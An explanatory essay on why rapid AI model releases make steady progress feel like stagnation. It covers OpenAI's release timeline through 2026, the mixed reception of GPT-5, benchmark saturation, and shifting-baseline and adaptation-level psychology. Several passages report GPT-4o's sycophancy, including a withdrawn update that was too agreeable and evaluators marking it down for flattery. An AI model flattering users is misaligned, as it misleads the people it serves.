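# Why steady AI progress can feel like stagnation when new models arrive every few weeks

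## How AI releases became frequent, and what a shifting baseline is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce text, computer code or other output in reply to a request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, once went almost three years between two major models. It and its rivals now each release a new model every few weeks, usually with a modest improvement. The models have improved on tests throughout this period, but many users and journalists have said that AI has stalled, most prominently after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

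### Releases, generations and intermediate models

A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. It can put the model into a product such as ChatGPT, offer it through an API (an interface that lets programmers use the model in their own software), or publish the trained model for anyone to download. The date a model is announced often differs from the date it becomes available in a particular product. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the announcement of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, while OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the start of its ChatGPT rollout to 9 July.

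A numbered generation is a model with a new whole number in its name, such as GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6. An intermediate model comes out between two generations. Some have a decimal, like GPT-4.5, and some have a name of their own, like o1 and o3, which OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Each company decides how big an improvement must be to get a new whole version number, because no technical rule sets the threshold. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, argued that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, and that the name would probably have suited that model better.

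A higher version number doesn't always mean a stronger model. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, with Terra at half the price of Sol and Luna at a fifth. GPT-6 added a larger size, Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6.1 Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra in performance at a lower cost, so GPT-6.1 Sol is slightly weaker despite its higher number.

OpenAI also changes models without renaming them. Its notes list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the August update, but that it was not "a new frontier-class model" and that the company could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. OpenAI withdrew the April update after four days because the model had become too agreeable.

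### OpenAI's releases from 2020 to 2026

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | New generation; barely able to follow instructions |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Training to follow instructions |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | Conversation |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | New generation; images as well as text as input |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Longer documents, lower price |
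| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Speech, images and text in one model |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | First reasoning model; the full o1 followed on 5 December |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest model at the time |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Coding; in ChatGPT from 14 May |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Stronger reasoning, with fewer major errors than o1 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | New generation; automatic switching between quick answers and longer reasoning |
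| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer, more natural answers |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Professional work |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Tone and conversational flow; a coding version came out on 5 February |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Reasoning and coding combined in one model |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Successor to GPT-5.4 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna |
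| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New generation; a limited set of organisations first |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Cheaper sizes of GPT-6 |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Near-Astra performance at a fifth of the price |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | A cheaper size for work and coding tools |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Better results on demanding tasks, with shorter output |

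OpenAI's release notes begin in July 2024 and match most of the dates after that. They have no launch entry for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, and their entry for GPT-5 is undated. The dates for those four models, for the models from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and for September 2026 come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public list that anyone can help correct. The technology site 9to5Mac gives the same date for GPT-5. The October and November 2026 dates also appear in OpenAI notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The dates for GPT-3 and InstructGPT come from Obsolete's account.

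In the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released two other main models. It released six in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another six in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The average wait between models fell from about eleven months to about four, and then to eight weeks.

These counts include each full-size, general-purpose model once and ignore the small, premium and coding versions. Including those versions changes the totals but hardly changes the trend. endoflife.date lists 21 text models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 23 with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, which it omits because they were previews, and 23 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Either way, OpenAI released the same number of models in less than half the time. The figure for the years before GPT-4 is less certain, since Obsolete also mentions an instruction-following version of GPT-3 from 2021, which would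 raise the count to three.

None of this shows how fast the models improved, since a company can deliver a year's progress in one release or in seven. *Release cadence* covers both how often new models come out and how large each step is. The investor Tomasz Tunguz counted about 20 releases a month across the major AI companies since November 2025. According to his *Model Release Exhaustion*, a large gain on an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis arrives about once a quarter, so most releases are smaller steps.

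Old models also disappear sooner. Apart from a short break in August 2025, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months. GPT-5.1 lasted four months, and GPT-5.5 a little under six. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat on 23 December 2026, less than half a year after its release. Programmers can often use a retired model through the API for a while, but people who use only ChatGPT cannot go back and compare it with newer models.

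Businesses that build on these models switch quickly too. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported figures from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. In November 2026, models in Vercel's traffic had a half-life of about six weeks, which usually means that a model loses half its use in that time. Most of the traffic ran on models less than two months old.

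This traffic passes through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects companies' finished applications to AI developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts it at tens of trillions of tokens a month, a token being a word or a piece of one. Because the index counts tokens rather than people, a few very busy applications can change the total substantially. It also leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. The gateway makes it easy to swap one model for another, so it attracts customers who like to switch, and Vercel has a commercial interest in persuading other companies to do the same. New models are also not necessarily the best available. Tunguz found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, went to models below the state of the art. Still, Vercel's customers, at least, normally use very recent models day to day.

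### The shifting baseline

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly published a short article on how his colleagues judged the decline of fish stocks. He argued that each generation of scientists took the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. When the next generation started work, there were fewer fish, and it took that smaller number as normal. Pauly called this a shifting baseline.

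A shifting baseline can hide a large loss. Suppose a fish stock starts at 100 and shrinks by a fifth during each of three scientists' successive careers, falling to 80, then 64, then 51. Each scientist correctly reports a loss of 20%, but none reports that about half the original stock has gone.

In AI the baseline rises. Suppose each new model is 10% better than the last on some imaginary scale of quality. GPT-6 Astra came seven steps after GPT-5, so it would be almost twice as good (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). A user who compares each new model only with the previous one sees seven 10% improvements and may never notice that quality has almost doubled.

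The comparison with fisheries is limited because the AI baseline moves within months. Pauly's young scientists had never seen the older, larger stocks, whereas someone who used GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 lived through the whole change. If that person's baseline has moved, explaining it requires a different mechanism from the one Pauly described. One candidate is *habituation*, in which a person responds less strongly to something as it becomes familiar. Another is a change of *reference point*, the level of quality with which a person compares a new thing, consciously or not.

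Obsolete argues that people by default compare a new model with the best alternative available, which tends to be a rival's model from the last few months rather than an older model from the same company. These rivals perform similarly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best models of four companies were within 25 points of one another. A 25-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. Someone who tries two such models side by side should expect to notice very little difference, however much both have improved since 2023.

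### Felt progress and measured progress

*Felt progress* is how much improvement people say they notice. If most users say a new chatbot writes letters no better than the old one, felt progress in letter-writing is close to zero. *Measured progress* is improvement on a test that stays the same across models. According to Obsolete, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

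SWE-bench Verified is an example of a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86%.

MMLU also illustrates *saturation*, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum on a test that it can no longer show improvement. GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, leaving only 14 points to gain. GPT-5 could not repeat that jump, so its gain of a few points looks like a stall by comparison. Harder tests soon saturate too. Stanford HAI found that some tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate within months, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

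A *time horizon* partly avoids this ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, the research group METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, and gives the same tasks to models. METR's figure for GPT-4 was about five minutes. Because the unit is time and not a percentage, the scale has no upper limit, though someone has to keep supplying longer tasks.

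Felt progress might fall behind measured progress for three main reasons. People may get used to improvement and raise their standards, so a gain of the same size impresses them less than it once did. The gains may have become smaller, in which case people who feel a stall are noticing a real slowdown. Or the gains may be as large as before but fall on tasks most users never try, such as advanced mathematics or long programming jobs.

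## How GPT-5 was expected and received in August 2025

### What OpenAI had led people to expect

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people expected GPT-5 within about a year. In mid-2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5 at the Aspen Ideas Festival. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"* quotes him complaining that GPT-4 "can't do much in the way of reasoning" and makes mistakes no six-year-old would make. He expected GPT-5 to fix many of these problems, but said OpenAI didn't know yet and still had a lot of work to do.

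OpenAI then released several models under other names. One of them, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025 and was much larger than GPT-4. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, argues that people had expected this model to be GPT-5, and that OpenAI gave it a lower number because its performance was so disappointing. Altman introduced it as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks".

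The same month, Altman announced that GPT-5 would be a system combining several of OpenAI's technologies, including o3, which the company would no longer release separately. He presented this as a simplification for ChatGPT users, who had to choose from a long menu of models with confusingly similar names. He said OpenAI hated the menu as much as they did.

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that in April, Altman delayed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini on their own. This gave ChatGPT subscribers sixteen weeks to get used to o3's abilities before GPT-5 came out, whereas under the February plan users would have first encountered them in GPT-5.

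Altman still described GPT-5 in grand terms before the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that he told journalists it felt like "a PhD-level expert in any topic". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Ian Krietzberg's launch-day report for the news site Puck, quotes him calling the model "very A.G.I.-like". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's stated goal, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Those models included o3, so OpenAI was inviting readers to compare GPT-5 with the model beside which it would look least impressive.

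### The first week

On 7 August, ChatGPT users got a group of models under one name, GPT-5. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, answered the harder ones. A program called a router chose between them for each message, based on the kind of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools the answer might need and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions took over.

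GPT-5's fast model replaced GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Thinking replaced o3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. OpenAI immediately began removing the older models from ChatGPT's menu. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o, reports that OpenAI had the model write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

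Complaints began within hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* collected examples of GPT-5 failing at simple problems, such as finding x in 5.9 = x + 5.11. Some performance charts in the broadcast were wrong, which Altman attributed to tired staff. A Reddit user accused OpenAI of the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users had lost workflows that depended on a particular model, and others felt they had lost a companion.

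Altman responded the next day in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Altman wrote that the router had been out of action for part of launch day, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". Subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI would also double their message limits and show which model had answered each question. Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 Thinking 200 messages a week, according to The Decoder, but by 10 August Altman was promising 3,000.

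On 14 August, about an hour after OpenAI updated GPT-5 to restore some of GPT-4o's warmth, Altman and other executives had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," Altman said, according to The Verge's account, excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. He added that traffic from programmers had doubled in 48 hours, that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day, and that many people loved the router. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, he explains that the company removed GPT-4o because it had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model. Asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he said he had "not an ounce of that".

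OpenAI's executives never conceded that progress had slowed. Altman told reporters that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them (Eva Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). He also said that OpenAI could have built another giant model but had chosen one cheap enough to run for everybody. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that "our scaling laws still hold", meaning that models still improved predictably with more data and computing power.

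The usage figures are weaker evidence of satisfaction than OpenAI suggested. People try a new model before they know whether they like it, and anyone who opened ChatGPT that week was using GPT-5 whether they wanted to or not. The figures still show that the backlash on Reddit didn't drive users away in large numbers.

### What reviewers thought

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". In an X post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), he wrote, "My work here is truly done." The computer scientist Cal Newport was more tentative. In his New Yorker essay *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he noted that many had hoped for "the next significant leap in A.I. capabilities" and that early reviewers liked some of the model's features. Both men treated GPT-5 as a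 test of whether making models bigger still brings worthwhile improvements.

Other reviewers were more favourable. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that "what we're getting is still phenomenal". He thought OpenAI had set itself an impossible task, since the model would have had to be AGI and also cheap enough for the world's most widely used AI product. Understanding AI's reviewer called GPT-5 "a solid model" and the most capable they had ever used, but not a dramatic breakthrough.

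The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the model "an incremental step in benchmarks and a 'meh' in vibes for experts". He also wrote that it was in line with existing trends, and that for the 98% of users who pay nothing it was "the best ChatGPT yet". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considered GPT-5 "a good (but not great) set of models" in *GPT-5s Are Alive* and called the launch botched.

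These reviewers disagree more about what to compare GPT-5 with than about the model itself. Marcus compared it with AGI, and Wildeford with a trend line. Zvi flatly rejects the idea of a stall, but accepts that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o and o3 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

People who rarely used AI also came to believe that GPT-5 had failed, presumably from the news or from colleagues. In a follow-up titled *GPT-5*, Zvi quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, on the mood in Washington. Kasten said that "tons of people who barely use AI" had been asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

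People were disappointed for at least four reasons: the name had raised expectations, they compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old, the launch had faults, and some users were attached to GPT-4o's manner. Only the comparison with recent models involves a shifting baseline. The more of the disappointment the other three reasons explain, the less we can learn from the episode about people getting used to progress.

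### The name

Some experts were disappointed on launch day, before they could have used GPT-5 much, which is the best evidence that the name mattered. John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg that the model would be better than its predecessors but would disappoint people "given that it's the big version number". He thought "GPT-4.2" would have been a fairer name. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, later told the Financial Times that people had expected "something totally new" from GPT-5.

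They had some reason to. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could take on new tasks without retraining, and GPT-4 was so far ahead that Understanding AI estimates rivals needed a year to catch up. Understanding AI and Wildeford think the GPT-5 name should have gone to o1, and Obsolete also thinks it belonged to an earlier reasoning model. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI had no model that could live up to the name, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a product.

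People could have been disappointed in GPT-5 even if their standards had not changed. They were comparing it with a promise and with their memory of three large jumps, the last more than two years earlier. People who had paid no attention to AI since 2023 could have felt the same disappointment, perhaps more strongly, because they had missed everything in between.

### Comparison with o3 and recent rivals

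For people who followed AI closely, GPT-5 had tough competition. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 earlier the same week. Wildeford reviewed independent test results and found GPT-5 behind Opus 4.1 at fixing software bugs, level with Google's and xAI's models on science questions, and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on abstract puzzles. It led Google's Gemini only slightly in the Arena's blind votes.

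The gain over o3 was also modest, and part of it was hard to see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% less text, including the reasoning it does before answering. That saved considerable computing power, which OpenAI was short of, but a subscriber would mainly notice a shorter wait. Nabeel Qureshi, one of many early users Zvi quoted, found GPT-5 Thinking sometimes better than o3 and sometimes worse, and kept asking both the same question.

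Zvi argues that earlier releases had already delivered the most impressive gains. People credited reasoning to o1 and o3, forgot how much GPT-4o had improved on GPT-4, and judged GPT-5 only on the gains that remained. Peter Gostev, whom Zvi quotes, went back to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. Gostev wrote that GPT-5 was a fairly small step from o3, but he called the claim that two years had brought only a small update "demonstrably false".

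One critic's remark suggests that the baseline for comparison had moved. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, as saying that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, while "four to five was not noticeably better". If "four" means the GPT-4 of March 2023, that is very hard to reconcile with test results such as those on SWE-bench Verified. It makes more sense if "four" had come to mean GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model until that week and which OpenAI had improved several times. Falcon didn't specify which model he meant, so this is a guess.

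People deciding which model to pay for in August 2025 had good reason to compare GPT-5 with o3 or Claude, and GPT-4's abilities in 2023 were irrelevant to that choice. But it is a mistake to judge how far AI has come since 2023 by a small difference between GPT-5 and a model released a few months earlier.

The evidence that this happened comes mostly from commentators explaining other people's reactions. No one seems to have surveyed ordinary users about which model they were comparing GPT-5 with.

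### The router and other launch faults

Altman had an obvious interest in blaming a fault that OpenAI had already fixed, but others found the same unevenness. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access, reported that the router classified one test request as easy about two-thirds of the time. That choice could greatly affect the quality of the answer, so two people could ask GPT-5 the same question and get very different results. Willison noted on 9 August that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest reasoning setting, but below GPT-4.1, a model released in April, at its lowest.

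This makes the first reviews hard to interpret. Zvi warned that it was often unclear whether someone was reacting to the fast model, GPT-5 Thinking or the router, and he suspected that many unhappy reviewers had used the wrong one. OpenAI also changed the limits and the menu within days, so a complaint from 7 August might no longer have applied by the 10th.

The broken router can't fully explain the mixed reception. Mollick's complaint about sometimes getting the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst came after the repair. Programmers who used GPT-5 through the API, where no router chose between the two models, were also divided, and one compared it to a lottery.

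Some evidence also suggests that opinion didn't simply recover once OpenAI had fixed the fault. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, checked whether its results depended on the long period it covered after each release. For GPT-5, the reaction in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with the study's main results. The fault lasted only part of one day, so it is unlikely to explain the whole reaction that followed, although it may have affected the mood.

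GPT-4o, the model users were begging to have back in August 2025, had also had a rocky launch fifteen months earlier. The same study's paraphrased posts about GPT-4o include one from a paying subscriber who couldn't use any of the features OpenAI had demonstrated, and another complaining that the hype always came before the product.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI had deliberately changed the model's manner. In its launch post, it described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer emojis. On tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

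Many users disliked the result. Roytburg quotes comparisons with an "overworked secretary" and a Reddit user who described having "lost my only friend overnight". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. The comments were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such feelings were. Altman put the share of users with unhealthy relationships to ChatGPT at "way under" 1%, though many people could miss its friendly tone without having such a relationship.

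Users' attachment to GPT-4o lasted much longer than the launch problems. They protested again when OpenAI permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, which gave warmer answers, and GPT-5.2. But these users' baseline had hardly moved. They still wanted the model they had known in the summer of 2025, and better mathematics scores did not make up for losing it.

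Their complaint is also weak evidence about the pace of progress, because someone can believe that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o and still enjoy talking to it less. But amid the general outcry, their posts looked like further proof that the new model was a step back.

### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Two tests compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with their names hidden, which removes the influence of the names and loyalty to GPT-4o. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran the more careful test. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations in which both models, labelled only A and B in random order, answered the same prompts. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied.

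Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of the time, a slim margin for what Surge calls a clear preference. If the evaluators had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one such test in eight. Their comments are more informative than the total. Evaluators found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent but marked it down for sycophancy in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5. They also thought more than half of both models' responses sounded robotic.

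An anonymous developer built the other test, a public website where visitors chose between two answers in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. People who used AI for technical work tended to favour GPT-5, while those who used it for company or creative writing often favoured GPT-4o. Nobody published the number of voters, and the people who posted their results may not be representative of everyone who voted. The developer also told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, so that voters couldn't recognise them. This probably removed some of the mannerisms that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

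Neither test used GPT-5 Thinking. Surge left out science and advanced reasoning and asked for prompts such as venting or requests for sensitive advice. Talking to an unnamed chatbot for an hour or two also does little to reproduce the experience of losing one that a person has talked to every day for a year. The tests do suggest that most people found the fast GPT-5 about as good as GPT-4o in ordinary conversation, so it fell short of the leap OpenAI had advertised but was not the disaster described on Reddit.

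### Newcomers to reasoning models

How much GPT-5 offered people depended on what they had used before. Subscribers who chose o3 every day already had a strong reasoning model, so GPT-5 brought them a modest improvement, along with a tight weekly limit and a router to work around. Several of the heavy users Zvi quotes ended up manually selecting GPT-5 Thinking for everything, much as they had once selected o3.

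Few ChatGPT users were using reasoning models before GPT-5. On 10 August Altman published figures, reproduced by Willison, for the share of users who used one on a given day. After GPT-5's release, the share rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) argued from the earlier figures that OpenAI and the public saw the launch so differently because the company had been looking at abilities that most of its customers had never tried. Qureshi was lukewarm about GPT-5 Thinking but thought the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was "a huge upgrade" for the typical user.

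That judgement came from an expert imagining someone else's experience, and Altman's figures give some reason to doubt it. Despite high curiosity in the first days, 93% of free users were not using a reasoning model on a given day, though OpenAI was still extending GPT-5 to all its users. Those of them who already had GPT-5 were getting its fast model, which Surge's evaluators, if anything, liked slightly less than GPT-4o.

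## The view that people get used to improvement

Some writers attribute the disappointment with GPT-5 mainly to the people judging it. They think AI is improving about as fast as before, or faster, and that users miss this because they soon come to expect each improvement.

### The case for steady progress

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it took in text and images and produced only text, and that was enough to shock people. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, asks how the world would have reacted if GPT-4 had also been able to search the internet, run its own code, generate images and hold a spoken conversation. ChatGPT could do all of this by August 2025, but it had gained these abilities one at a time, and few people counted them in GPT-5's favour.

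Lovely's main evidence that progress continued is METR's time horizon, which rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. He concedes that a 33-fold increase followed by a 27-fold increase looks like a relative slowdown, but the second took five months less. Growth was slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when the horizon doubled about every 6.1 months, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when it doubled about every 6.7 months.

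Lovely thinks an unusual few months set people's expectations of AI progress. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared less than four months apart, and the first ChatGPT ran on technology that was nearly a year old. The public therefore saw a backlog of progress almost at once and took that pace as normal. Obsolete calls the result a "boiling frog situation", after the fable in which a frog stays in a pan of water because the water heats up slowly. OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually gives society time to respond to them. Lovely worries that small releases have instead made people indifferent.

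He thinks habit is only part of the explanation. He also argues that the biggest recent gains are in programming and mathematics, where non-experts can't easily see them, and that there are fewer new kinds of tasks left for later models to take on. Either could make progress feel stagnant even to someone whose standards hadn't changed.

Julian Schrittwieser made a broader argument in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He works at Anthropic and previously helped build DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. The post compares talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. Schrittwieser thinks people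 make similar mistakes about AI. They see a model make errors at a task that was science fiction a few years ago and conclude that AI will never do it well. Or they chat with two consecutive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped.

Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. On METR's scale, models passed that mark early. Understanding AI reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That estimate is for a 50% success rate, well short of a reliable day's work, but it shows that the trend had not levelled off when Schrittwieser's critics thought it had.

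Others share his diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness". Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who expects the trend to flatten has to explain why. By a simple rule for trends of unknown length, a trend that has lasted *t* years has an *x*/(*t* + *x*) chance of ending within *x* more years. If all we know about AI is that it has improved rapidly for about seven years, the chance that this trend ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%.

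Gary Marcus rejects this kind of extrapolation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls it the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby doubles in weight in its first four months but doesn't keep doubling at that rate. He expects AI to run into limits such as shortages of energy or chips. Covid partly supports his view, since cases didn't double forever, but they kept doubling long after most commentators had dismissed the danger.

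But being bad at extrapolating curves only explains why people fail to foresee growth, as they did in February 2020. A feeling of stagnation is a judgement about the recent past. A person who thinks little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5 has overlooked growth that already happened. To explain that, we need a reason why people stop noticing improvements they have lived through.

Test scores can't explain why progress feels like stagnation, because they measure models, not people. If people's standards are rising, they should judge the same model more harshly over time. We wouldn't expect this if the feeling came from a real slowdown or from gains in specialised fields.

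### How standards follow experience

The psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory, the classic account of moving standards, in the middle of the twentieth century. In this theory, people judge what they perceive against an internal neutral point, the adaptation level, which combines their past and present experience. Helson calculated it as a weighted geometric mean. If someone has lifted weights of 100 and 400 grams, and each weight counts equally, their adaptation level is the square root of 100 × 400, or 200 grams, so a 200-gram weight feels neither heavy nor light. If they then lift 800 grams, the level rises to about 317 grams and the 200-gram weight feels light.

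*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots. They argue that a person's standard comes from every model they have used. A better model from Google can therefore make someone think less of a ChatGPT model that hasn't changed.

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the same idea to happiness. When people's lives improve, their standards rise too, so they end up about as satisfied as before. They called this the hedonic treadmill. It fits the well-known pattern, mentioned by Chen and colleagues, that rising national incomes haven't brought lasting increases in reported happiness.

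Later research found that people often don't adapt completely. A 2006 review by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon cited a 17-year German survey in which about a quarter of participants ended up significantly more or less satisfied with life than at the start. People also adapt to some events more fully than others. Many return to their earlier level of satisfaction within a few years of marrying, but unemployment can lower it lastingly. So we can't assume that people will get used to every improvement in AI. Someone who no longer has to wait a week for a programmer may stay pleased about it for years.

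The treadmill also concerns how people feel, which can differ from what they judge to be true. A subscriber may get no thrill from a new model and still tell a friend, correctly, that it is much better than last year's. The treadmill may explain the missing thrill, but felt progress is closer to that judgement.

Even when people's standards adapt, steady progress shouldn't feel like stagnation. Suppose a person's first chatbot is 50 points better than they expected, each later model adds 10 points, and after each model their standard moves halfway towards what they have just used. The second model then beats their standard by 35 points, the third by 27.5 and the fourth by about 24. The surprise shrinks quickly at first, then levels off at 20 points. This would explain why no later model has felt like the first encounter with ChatGPT, but each one would still be a pleasant surprise.

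Steady progress would feel like a stall only if people got used to the pace of improvement as well as the quality of the models. Someone who expects every release to score 10 points higher won't be surprised by a 10-point gain and will be disappointed by an 8-point one. Lovely hints at this when he allows that GPT-5 might be slow compared with the "ludicrous pace we've grown accustomed to". The psychological studies he could draw on are mostly about people adapting to a level, so the claim that people also adapt to a rate of change would need its own evidence.

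### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Adaptation-level theory doesn't specify how fast standards move. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how fast they move for weather, using 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could see whether people who had recently experienced unusual temperatures still commented on them.

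In cold weather, people at first commented more when the temperature was 3°C below the old average, but after more than five years of such cold they no longer did. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Hot, humid weather stopped seeming unusual even faster, though the estimates for it are less precise.

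Moore and colleagues then tested whether unusual temperatures had stopped bothering people or people had just stopped mentioning them. They measured the mood of tweets that weren't about the weather and found that unusual temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years of repetition, so people had come to see these temperatures as normal without getting more comfortable in them.

The equivalent in AI would be a person who stops talking about improvements but still benefits from them. Many people who call AI progress disappointing also use AI more than they did a year ago. If the weather is a guide, the two are compatible, and the number of excited posts about a new model is a poor measure of how much good it does. The analogy is limited because cold and humid heat hurt the body directly, while a model helps only people who find a use for it.

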